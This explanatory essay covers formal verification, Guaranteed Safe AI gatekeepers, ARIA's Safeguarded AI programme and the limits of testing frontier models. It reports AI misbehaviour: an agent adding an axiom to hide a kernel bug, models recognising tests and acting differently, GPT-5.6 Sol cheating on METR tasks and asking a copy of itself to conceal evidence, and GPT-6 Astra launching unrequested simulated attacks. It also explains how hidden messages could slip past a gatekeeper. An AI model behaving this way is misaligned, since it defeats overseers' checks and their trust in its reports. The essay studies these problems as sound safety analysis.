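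People are not very good at judging whether a specification is strong enough. In an example Lahiri describes, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

An automated method found the mistake. It starts from an example with a known answer, such as the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, whose common elements are 2 and 3. A good specification has to accept this answer. The method then makes the answer wrong, for instance by deleting both numbers, and checks whether the specification rejects it. This specification accepted the wrong answer. The repaired version also requires every element found in both lists to appear in the result.

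TiCoder has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. If the task is to find the elements two lists have in common, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder. Another system, 3DGen, turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, and a separate tool generated verified code from them. Most of this evidence comes from small, self-contained tasks, and the network formats already had detailed public definitions.

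All of these tools replace a formula that is hard to read with examples that are easy to judge. This amounts to testing the specification, so a mistake that none of the examples reveals will go undetected. The main advantage of the loop, that a sound checker rejects false proofs even from a dishonest model, does not extend to specifications. Such a model could draft a specification with a deliberate gap, and the checker would still accept a valid proof that the system meets it.

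The xv6 project shows how much auditing a large theorem needs. The statement of its theorem about console output depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, of which 1,591 specify what the system may print and most of the rest describe the machine. It also depends on about 21,000 lines of the official processor model. To know exactly what the theorem guarantees, a reader has to study about 26,000 lines, nearly four times the length of the kernel, or trust the people who wrote them.

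The theorem also has a gap similar to the one in the sorting example. It limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out and note that running xv6 is enough to show that it does produce output.

The researchers missed a worse gap for some time. Their theorem about surviving power cuts assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it did not cover files saved before the cut. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished. In another case, an agent that could not complete a proof added an axiom that covered up a bug in the kernel. People can catch this kind of cheating automatically because the checker can list the axioms behind a theorem,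 but the checker cannot detect that a theorem is irrelevant.

Lahiri is right about where the work is going, but the xv6 project suggests that the remaining work is manageable for software of this kind. The team wrote about 85,000 lines of specifications for individual parts of the kernel, but nobody had to audit them all, because the checker rejects the final theorem if the parts do not fit together. The processor model can be reused for other programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested it against an emulator, a simulated chip and a physical circuit board, and trying to prove things about it exposed an error in the official processor model. Because proofs were easy to attempt, they also used them to improve their specifications. When they were unsure of one, they had an agent try to prove it and looked at where the proof got stuck.

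### Correct software and safe AI

All these proofs are about ordinary programs. The theorem about xv6 would hold even if Claude, which wrote most of the proof, were trying to deceive its users, so it is no evidence that Claude is honest. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not yet proved that one process cannot leak data to another, so a dishonest AI that wrote a similar kernel could hide a leak in it and still supply a valid proof of everything they proved.

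Tegmark argues that people should have their most powerful neural networks turn what they have learned into ordinary software, with proofs, and deploy that software instead of the networks themselves. If an AI found a new way to steer a rocket to a space station, engineers would run the verified steering program on the rocket instead of the AI. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of what they have learned in this way.

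The rocket is a favourable example, because engineers can state where it should go and how much fuel it may burn. The compilers and kernels of 2026 support the conjecture for tasks like this. For a tutor, a doctor's assistant or an agent that runs errands online, nobody has a specification that the exported program could be proved to meet. Lahiri lists as an open question what a formal requirement would mean for a machine-learning system. The plan would also require companies to stop selling direct access to their models, which is now their main business.

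Cheap proofs could help sooner by improving the software that confines an AI system. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among measures for securing AI. Their example was a mechanism that provably stops an AI system from sending data out without permission. The xv6 theorem already covers a related case. A user can run any unverified program in a restricted mode, and the program cannot alter files unless the process that started it had already opened them. The proof still does not cover what the program can learn from other processes or pass on to them.

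## The Guaranteed Safe AI plan and the British programme built on it

Verified software can confine an AI system, but it passes on any command the system is allowed to send, including harmful ones. Since 2023 a group of researchers has proposed extending the proofs to cover the effects of those commands. In 2024 ARIA, the British research agency, began funding attempts to do this.

### The case for proof as the only path

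Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 manifesto is titled *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. They assume that future AI systems will be at least as good at breaking into computers as the best human hackers, and that some will be hostile or work for hostile people. Unless a defence is proven to have no gaps, they think such a system will very likely find one. But no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and people can demand proofs even from an AI they do not trust.

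Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this demand into machines in several layers:

- *Proof-carrying code* applies Necula and Lee's technique to software written by AI.
- *Provably compliant hardware* includes chips that refuse to run any other kind of code.
- *Provable contracts* are secure devices that check a rule before they allow a physical action, such as a drone's take-off.
- *Provable meta-contracts* control who may create or change the other contracts, for example by a vote.

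Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the group would have to get past every layer of protection. The chips would not run an uncertified AI, the design program would need a proof that its product was safe for humans, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would need proofs of safety to operate.

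The paper's claim that proof is the only path that *guarantees* control is less bold than it sounds, because it is close to true by definition. Whether another method could give enough confidence depends on whether attackers will find any gap that nobody has ruled out. It is fair to assume they will if the software is connected to the internet, given how easily DARPA's red team took over an unverified quadcopter, but this is less obvious for a system that attackers cannot study at leisure.

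The plan also needs nearly everyone to take part, because a group with enough ordinary chips could ignore it. Tegmark and Omohundro call for global industry standards and compare the plan to drug approval, except that chips would enforce the rules automatically. They suggest starting with smaller projects that are useful without worldwide agreement, such as computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials.

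### World model, specification and verifier

Eight months later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combined this and several related proposals into one framework. Its 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Under the paper's definition of Guaranteed Safe AI, the world model must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. The verifier then shows that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification in that model.

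Tegmark and Omohundro expected verified programs to replace most deployed neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a network that nobody understands, provided the verifier checks its output. They suspect that describing the world will often be easier than describing a capable AI, and they point to chess, where the rules are far simpler than any good strategy. Their framework can block a harmful action, but it gives up part of what the early advocates wanted, a proof that the AI has good goals and will keep them.

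*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that tests alone are not enough for dangerous systems. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI spent months evaluating, but whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. It also cites bridges, about a quarter of those built in the 1870s having collapsed within the decade, before better engineering theory cut the rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports using explicit models, though bridge engineers rely on approximate calculations and generous safety margins rather than proofs.

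The paper ranks the options for each of the three parts by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table summarizes the three scales.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and probability, often written by AI, then tested or fully audited by experts | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics, or a proof that holds in every possible world |
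| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or plain-language rules that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or formal rules in which a neural network interprets some of the terms | Hand-written rules for broad properties, or a complete encoding of everything people want |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or ordinary tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every case if they ran forever | A known limit on what a search has missed, a sound bound on the chance of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

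"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at one of the top three levels. A designer can mix levels, for instance by modelling a sensor very strictly and human behaviour loosely. But a proof gives little assurance if its world model is a simulator that nobody can inspect.

### One command on its way to the power grid

Balancing an electricity grid is one of the applications that supporters mention most. Suppose an AI system schedules five gas-fired units, each able to supply 250 megawatts (MW). To save fuel, it proposes shutting one of them down for the next half hour. (The figures are invented.)

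The world model consists of four statements about that half hour:

- Demand will be between 900 and 1,000 MW.
- Wind farms will supply at least 150 MW.
- A battery can supply another 150 MW throughout.
- Each running gas unit has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others.

The specification is that the chance of supply falling short of demand must be no more than 10 in a million.

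The verifier has to show that the proposal meets this limit. With four gas units running, the grid has at least 1,300 MW, including wind and battery power. If one unit fails, the grid still has 1,050 MW, which is enough. If two fail, it may have only 800 MW. A shortage therefore requires at least two units to fail. There are six possible pairs, and each pair has at most a one in a million chance of failing together, so the chance of a shortage is at most six in a million. The AI writes this argument as a formal proof, and a proof checker confirms it.

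The *gatekeeper*, a program between the AI and the grid's controls, passes on a command only if it comes with a valid proof. It would pass on the command to shut down one unit. If the AI had proposed shutting down two, a single failure among the remaining three could cause a shortage, and the best available bound on the probability of a shortage would be 3 in 1,000. The gatekeeper would block that command, whether the AI was trying to save fuel or to cause a blackout.

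Dalrymple and colleagues add two safeguards that operate after approval. A monitor compares the world model with what is happening, and a simpler backup controller takes over if they disagree. If the wind supplied only 120 MW, one of the four statements would be false, and the backup controller would restart the fifth unit. Restarting takes time, so the AI must never put the grid in a state from which the backup could not recover it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Dalrymple's co-author Nora Ammann, describes a design that checks only this condition. At each step it verifies that the grid will still be recoverable two steps later, and otherwise hands control to the backup. Proofs over such short periods are much easier to find.

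A schedule can be safe for the grid and still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 schedules meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can convey ten bits of information to an accomplice. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For the grid, the specification might require the cheapest safe schedule and include a rule for breaking ties.

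With a fixed limit of 10 in a million, the gatekeeper could block even a command that reduced the risk. This would happen on a stormy day if the risk were 20 in a million and no command could bring it below the limit. One solution is to limit how much an action raises the risk compared with doing nothing. In the example, doing nothing leaves all five units running, so a shortage would require three failures, which has a chance of at most 1 in 100 million. Nearly all of the six-in-a-million risk therefore comes from the proposed shutdown.

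### Where the probability comes from

Few real systems are small enough to verify by counting pairs of failures. For larger ones, a verifier can use a *certificate*, a function that gives each state of the system a score and plays the same role as the invariant for the gas tank. Suppose the water in a hydroelectric reservoir rises by one unit a day with probability 0.9 and falls by one unit with probability 0.1, and the reservoir is too big ever to fill. The certificate gives a reservoir holding c units a score of (1/9) to the power c, so an empty one scores 1. Tomorrow's score will be a ninth of today's with probability 0.9 and nine times today's with probability 0.1, which averages to 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 times today's score. For any positive score that does not rise on average, the chance of ever reaching 1 is at most the starting score. A reservoir that starts with five units therefore has at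 most a 1 in 59,049 chance of ever running dry.

Finding a suitable score for a real grid is hard, but checking one is much easier, so an untrusted neural network can do the search.

Both bounds hold only relative to the world model. The figure of six in a million depends on gas units failing independently. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a cold spell will cut off the gas supply to all of them, the real risk is about 106 in a million, more than ten times the limit, even though every step of the proof is still correct.

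Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this problem in a footnote. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the policy will meet the specification in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and each step lasts half an hour, this minimum probability is 99.5 percent for a day but about 17 percent for a year. The true probability may be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause harm.

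The value of ε has to come from data or expert judgement, not from a theorem. By the 3/n rule, showing that ε is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 half-hour periods in which the model was never wrong, or 17 years on one grid. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore still needs testing to establish ε, but of the world model instead of the AI. This is an advantage because a good model of the grid remains valid when the operator installs a new AI, while test results for one AI model provide little evidence about its successor.

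An error rate ε measured while people ran the grid may also be far too low once an AI chooses the schedules. An AI that searches thousands of schedules for the cheapest one that passes will tend to find schedules whose risk the model understates, because those appear both cheap and safe.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson raised five objections to these proposals, three of them about the world model.

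Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, while AI systems act in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson thought the advocates were promising a zero failure rate for physical systems, which nobody has achieved for any machine.

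Martinez Sune replied that the goal of the 2024 paper is a bound on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Ammann added that a model can be accurate without being exact. The grid model only places demand between 900 and 1,000 MW, and the proof covers every value in that range. A model that allows everything the real system might do, along with some things it never would, is a *sound overapproximation*, and anything safe in such a model is also safe in reality.

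This answers Dickson's charge about zero failure rates, but it doesn't show that anyone can establish that a model is sound. The cold spell illustrates how easily a plausible model could be unsound. For physical systems, then, the guarantee will hold only if the model is sound, and that can only be estimated. Engineers make good use of such guarantees, but they are weaker than the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" implies.

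His next objection is that the worst threats are too complex to model. He argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

The best reply is that a useful proof can be about something much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro, in a comment under Ammann's response, said that he and Tegmark had in mind a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board, with a proof that the machine would make nothing else. That proof is feasible, since it only involves comparing sequences. But it covers much less than the 2023 paper described, where a design program would need proof that its products were "provably safe for humans". With an approved list, the board would have to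 assess the biology, and a new medicine would have to wait for its approval.

Ammann tried to keep some of the biology in the proof by suggesting a way to show that a virus cannot infect people. One would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and establish that none of the surface proteins would let the virus in. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, a drawback she accepts, and she concedes that it is beyond current abilities. It would miss other dangers, such as a sequence for a toxin or a crop disease.

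Dickson also noted that a model needs data about the present state of the world. Scientists at Google needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann's answer is again to use ranges. The grid operator doesn't need to know when each household will boil a kettle, as long as total demand stays under 1,000 MW. This works well for a grid because the habits of millions of people average out, but Ammann says it does not suit cases where one person's decision matters. Wider ranges can also rule out useful actions. If the operator could say only that demand would be between 700 and 1,200 MW, one failed unit might cause a shortage, and the gatekeeper would have to block the fuel-saving shutdown.

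Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that adequate models are possible. An AI can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so a world in which AI is that dangerous must be predictable enough to model. The inference is weak because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might approve. The AI's own model of the world may also be buried in billions of parameters, where nobody can audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and intelligibility may conflict when a model has to include human behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, describes sound simplifications of physical laws as hard to construct.

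### Help from AI and proofs about the wrong machine

Dickson's other two objections were about timing and trust. He agreed that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help with models and specifications, which he considered the harder part. If that help required superintelligence, it would arrive too late. Ammann expected ordinary AI assistants to be enough. They could draft parts of a model, suggest corrections and produce counterexamples, while people audited the result.

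The xv6 project supports what both of them say about proofs, and Dickson's view of where the difficulty lies. A kernel's surroundings are also only a processor and a disk, which other engineers have already documented in detail, while nobody has documented a national economy or an immune system that thoroughly.

His last objection is that a proof may describe a different machine from the one being used. A buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser cannot easily check that every circuit matches the design, and a user of an online chatbot cannot check anything. Ammann replied that cryptographic signatures could tie a proof to a particular system and that special hardware could reveal tampering, though she agreed that users would then have to trust the hardware. Inspectors would probably have to visit factories and data centres, as Dickson predicted. The problem matters most for agreements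 between rival companies or countries, because supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI hope that proofs will let parties verify each other's claims with little trust.

### Would restricted systems lose to unrestricted ones?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and turned down an offer to co-author it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

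His more distinctive objection is economic. Some advocates want people to deploy verified software written by AI instead of the AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes such software wherever it performs better, but doubts it can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Companies would keep using general models for everything else, and the risks of those models would remain. He also thinks an AI confined to answering questions will not stay confined. Someone can ask it which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeat this in a loop.

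Omohundro replied that an AI could take a formal specification of any problem people want solved and return a solution with a proof. He agreed that people could easily turn such a tool into an agent, and said this was why chips and other infrastructure had to enforce the rules. But small models that run on a phone were becoming capable enough to worry him, and rules enforced in large data centres would not reach them. His answer to competition therefore depends on nearly everyone adopting such controls.

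Ammann argues more modestly that although each application may be narrow, the same method could produce many of them, for grids, supply chains and research planning. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain to specify. That excludes much of what people use frontier models for. One commenter asked her what share of economically valuable work the method could cover. Any estimate of restricted systems' competitive disadvantage depends on that share.

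Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on her response, complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that it is necessary. This is a fair criticism of the debate as a whole, even if no single author does both. He was wrong to add that monitoring a system would be pointless if one really had a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring is meant to detect when that model fails.

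He also called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair so soon after the paper and pointed out that ARIA was already funding projects that could serve as a test.

### What ARIA set out to show

ARIA gave its programme, Safeguarded AI, a budget of £59 million and put David Dalrymple in charge. His original thesis appeared in early 2024, and work began in the middle of that year. The plan was for researchers to first show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations would then help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

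The work had three parts. One group of teams would develop tools, including a language for world models and software for storing and checking proofs. Another would train AI systems to use those tools. A third would apply the results to cyber-physical systems, which are physical systems run by computers.

The second part ended before its main phase began. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought commercial models would soon be able to do much of what he had planned to pay a special team to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and they did. The £18 million set aside for this work, nearly a third of the budget,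 went to the tools instead.

Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second call for cyber-physical applications. Projects from the first phase would continue, and a few might get extensions. One first-phase project, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and started work with industrial partners. The project has done useful preparation but has not yet shown an AI running a supply chain under a guarantee.

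According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the cancelled call was part of an effort to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general chat service, but rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The reasoning seems to be that a gatekeeper reduces the danger from a powerful model only if people can't easily use the model without it, since otherwise the gatekeeper protects only those who choose to use it. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depended on the same condition.

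### The new thesis of May 2026

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity.

 Companies and public bodies can adopt verified software one at a time, so this aim does not depend on a worldwide agreement.

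The choice also had practical reasons. Dalrymple had said in 2025 that projects in information technology give results sooner, which matters more if AI is going to change society quickly. His preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now use the internet to send data that used to travel through private wires. Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive, and ARIA now hopes to do with AI what HACMS did with expert labour. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

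The tools are still meant to cover more than software. Ammann wants a common language that can describe electronic circuits, power grids and epidemics, and can express both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. She compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, which most modern databases are based on. The proof software would let many AI agents work in parallel and would store a theorem only after a checker had accepted its proof. Other work is meant to help people audit specifications and assumptions, because people will have to trust these once machines produce the proofs.

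Her open questions include how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in question, which was Dickson's point about the wrong machine. She also writes that the benefit of AI assistance depends on how aligned and reliable the assistants are, and that the programme will keep monitoring whether frontier models can be expected to remain steerable through 2030. A proof checker would not catch a misleading world model, just as it would not catch a misleading specification.

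### What failed and what nobody tested

The schedule failed because AI progressed faster than Dalrymple expected. He designed a programme of more than three years, and the models overtook it in less than two. The faster progress was partly good news for the method, because ARIA expected others to supply the capabilities for free and dropped the training work. But it also brought forward the dangers that gatekeepers were supposed to contain.

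Hopes for coordination also fared badly. ARIA concluded, before it had completed its demonstrations, that governments and companies were unlikely to agree in time. This is the judgement of one programme's leaders, but they had good reason to want the opposite answer, and it counts against any plan that needs nearly universal gatekeepers.

Whether guarantees about physical systems can work is still an open question, and the programme's history is poor evidence either way. ARIA's stated reasons for the changes do not include a team trying to model a grid or a supply chain and finding it impossible, or a gatekeeper letting a dangerous command through. The call that would have funded more such attempts never opened. Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration remains reasonable.

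A convincing test would put an AI in charge of a real physical process, with a monitor, a backup controller and an upper limit on the probability of harm set in advance. It would also have to compare the system's performance with an unrestricted AI's, because a gatekeeper that blocks most useful actions would lose to competitors even if its proofs were perfect. Ammann still lists such systems among the programme's later goals. As of May 2026, she had not decided whether to hold another call for applications before the programme ends in 2027.

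## What tests of frontier models have shown, and what they cannot show

While ARIA was revising its programme, AI companies kept releasing frontier models on the basis of tests. The argument for relying on tests is that enough of them can show that serious failures are rare, even though they cannot cover every case. Engineers worked out long ago how much testing is needed to show this.

### Where the 3/n rule comes from

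The tester of the gas tank got her bound of 3/n by asking how high the failure rate f could be before n clean runs in a row had only a 5 percent chance of happening. That is the f at which

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so n × f ≈ 3 and f ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survive can claim, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk of death is below 3 percent.

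A single failure among n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A tester then needs about 4.7 million trials, instead of three million, to claim a failure rate below one in a million. Whether that rate is good enough depends on how often people use the system and what a failure does. At that rate, a model that handled a billion tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day, which might be acceptable if the failures were botched restaurant bookings but not if they were attacks on hospitals.

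### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

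In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement by testing. They considered a system that may fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. A single copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

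Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. Butler and Finelli analyzed data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th failure and its 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which invalidates much of the earlier testing.

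Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this result with an observer who begins with no opinion about a program. If the program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Anyone who is confident of a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand must have been nearly as confident before the test, for some other reason.

A company's record of releasing AI models without a disaster is weak evidence that its next model will be safe. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer initially considered every success rate equally likely, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten releases without a disaster, the chance that the eleventh goes well would be 11/12. This estimate assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, but it is usually more capable than any of them.

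A proof can justify more confidence than testing alone. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Verified kernels and compilers have since made that second claim look out of date. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) treats good design and proof as evidence that a system has no faults, and testing as evidence of how often it fails if it does have some. This distinction helps to combine the two methods. Suppose a proof leaves engineers 99 percent sure that a reactor's shutdown system is perfect, and 30,000 clean trials suggest that even a faulty version would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The chance of failure on any one demand is then roughly one in a million, which would have taken three million trials to support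 by testing alone. The 99 percent is still a judgement, and it has to allow for mistakes in the specification.

The length of the tests matters less for AI than it did for aircraft, because software is easy to copy. A company that could run a million copies of a model at once would complete 10 billion hours of testing in about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini had already noted that cheap computing made very long simulated tests possible. They warned that the main doubts would then be about other things, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each answer can be trusted. They also said they had never set a numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system.

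### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. All three assumptions are doubtful for a frontier model.

A tester might write 1,000 scenarios and run each one 3,000 times, for three million trials in all. If failure depends mainly on the scenario, she has sampled only 1,000 cases, and her bound on the failure rate is three in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Failures in use also come in clusters. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a wording that defeats the safeguards of one copy will probably work on all of them, and anyone who discovers it can publish it.

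Tests can predict a program's reliability in real use only if the test cases are a fair sample of what users will do. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. People give AI models new tools and tasks every week, and attackers look for inputs that the testers did not try.

Evaluation awareness can weaken this bound. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the n tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n × (1 − r) tests then measure how it behaves in use, and the bound becomes 3 divided by that number. Three million clean trials support a bound of only one in 10,000 if r is 99 percent, and no bound if r is 100 percent. Testers also do not know r, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

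### Evidence that models recognise tests

Early in 2024, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of unrelated documents. The model found it and added, unprompted, that the sentence was so out of place that it might have been inserted as a test. By 2025, such remarks were common enough for researchers to measure them. Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

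*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) studied Meta's Llama 3.3. A simple formula applied to the network's internal numbers could separate test prompts from real ones, so the network represents the difference whether or not its output mentions it. The formula also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that they look artificial to the model. The paper cites a finding by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of an alignment test.

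In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models behave differently when they recognise a test. They had trained models not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it, and the training cut the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a range of tests. But in one training run, the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Making a model more aware of being tested reduced its covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from models recognising the tests.

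### Three readings for one model

Tests can also go wrong when a model tries too hard to pass. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means the hours a skilled person needs for the task. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to about a day, then fits a curve relating success rate to task length and finds where it crosses 50 percent.

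In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. Instead of solving a task, it would exploit a bug in the test or use a strategy that the instructions ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

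| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest reading would put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the more capable Claude Mythos.

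More trials would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about what the test should count. A model that exploits a bug has failed to do the task, but it has also shown an ability that could be dangerous elsewhere. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

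METR also found the cheating reassuring in one respect. The model misbehaved openly, and OpenAI detected incidents inside the company and reported them to METR. These included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably also catch a model that was systematically seeking power. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

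Both a well-behaved model and a deceptive model that recognised the test would pass a test of honesty, so passing does little to distinguish them. That is why the reasoning makes bad results comforting and good results suspicious, even though this seems perverse. An evaluator needs other evidence to tell the two apart, such as the company's records of how it trained the model and what the model did in daily use. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot settle the question because it does not give outsiders access to such evidence.

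### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would behave in a simulated computer network when a task gave it the opportunity to exceed its instructions. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model launched unrequested supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks reach a victim through software that the victim relies on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the older GPT-5.5 was also less prone to these attacks than Astra, and that AISI stressed that no real system was involved.

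The result doesn't show how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks, so they measured the model rather than the product customers received. And if Astra recognised the simulation, it might have behaved better because someone was watching, or worse because there was no real victim.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the individual percentages, because the models faced the same simulation. It would mislead only if they responded differently to being in one. A nearly fivefold increase is useful evidence for a developer deciding whether a new model needs tighter limits than the last, even if neither percentage carries over to real use.

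### Tests that reached real systems

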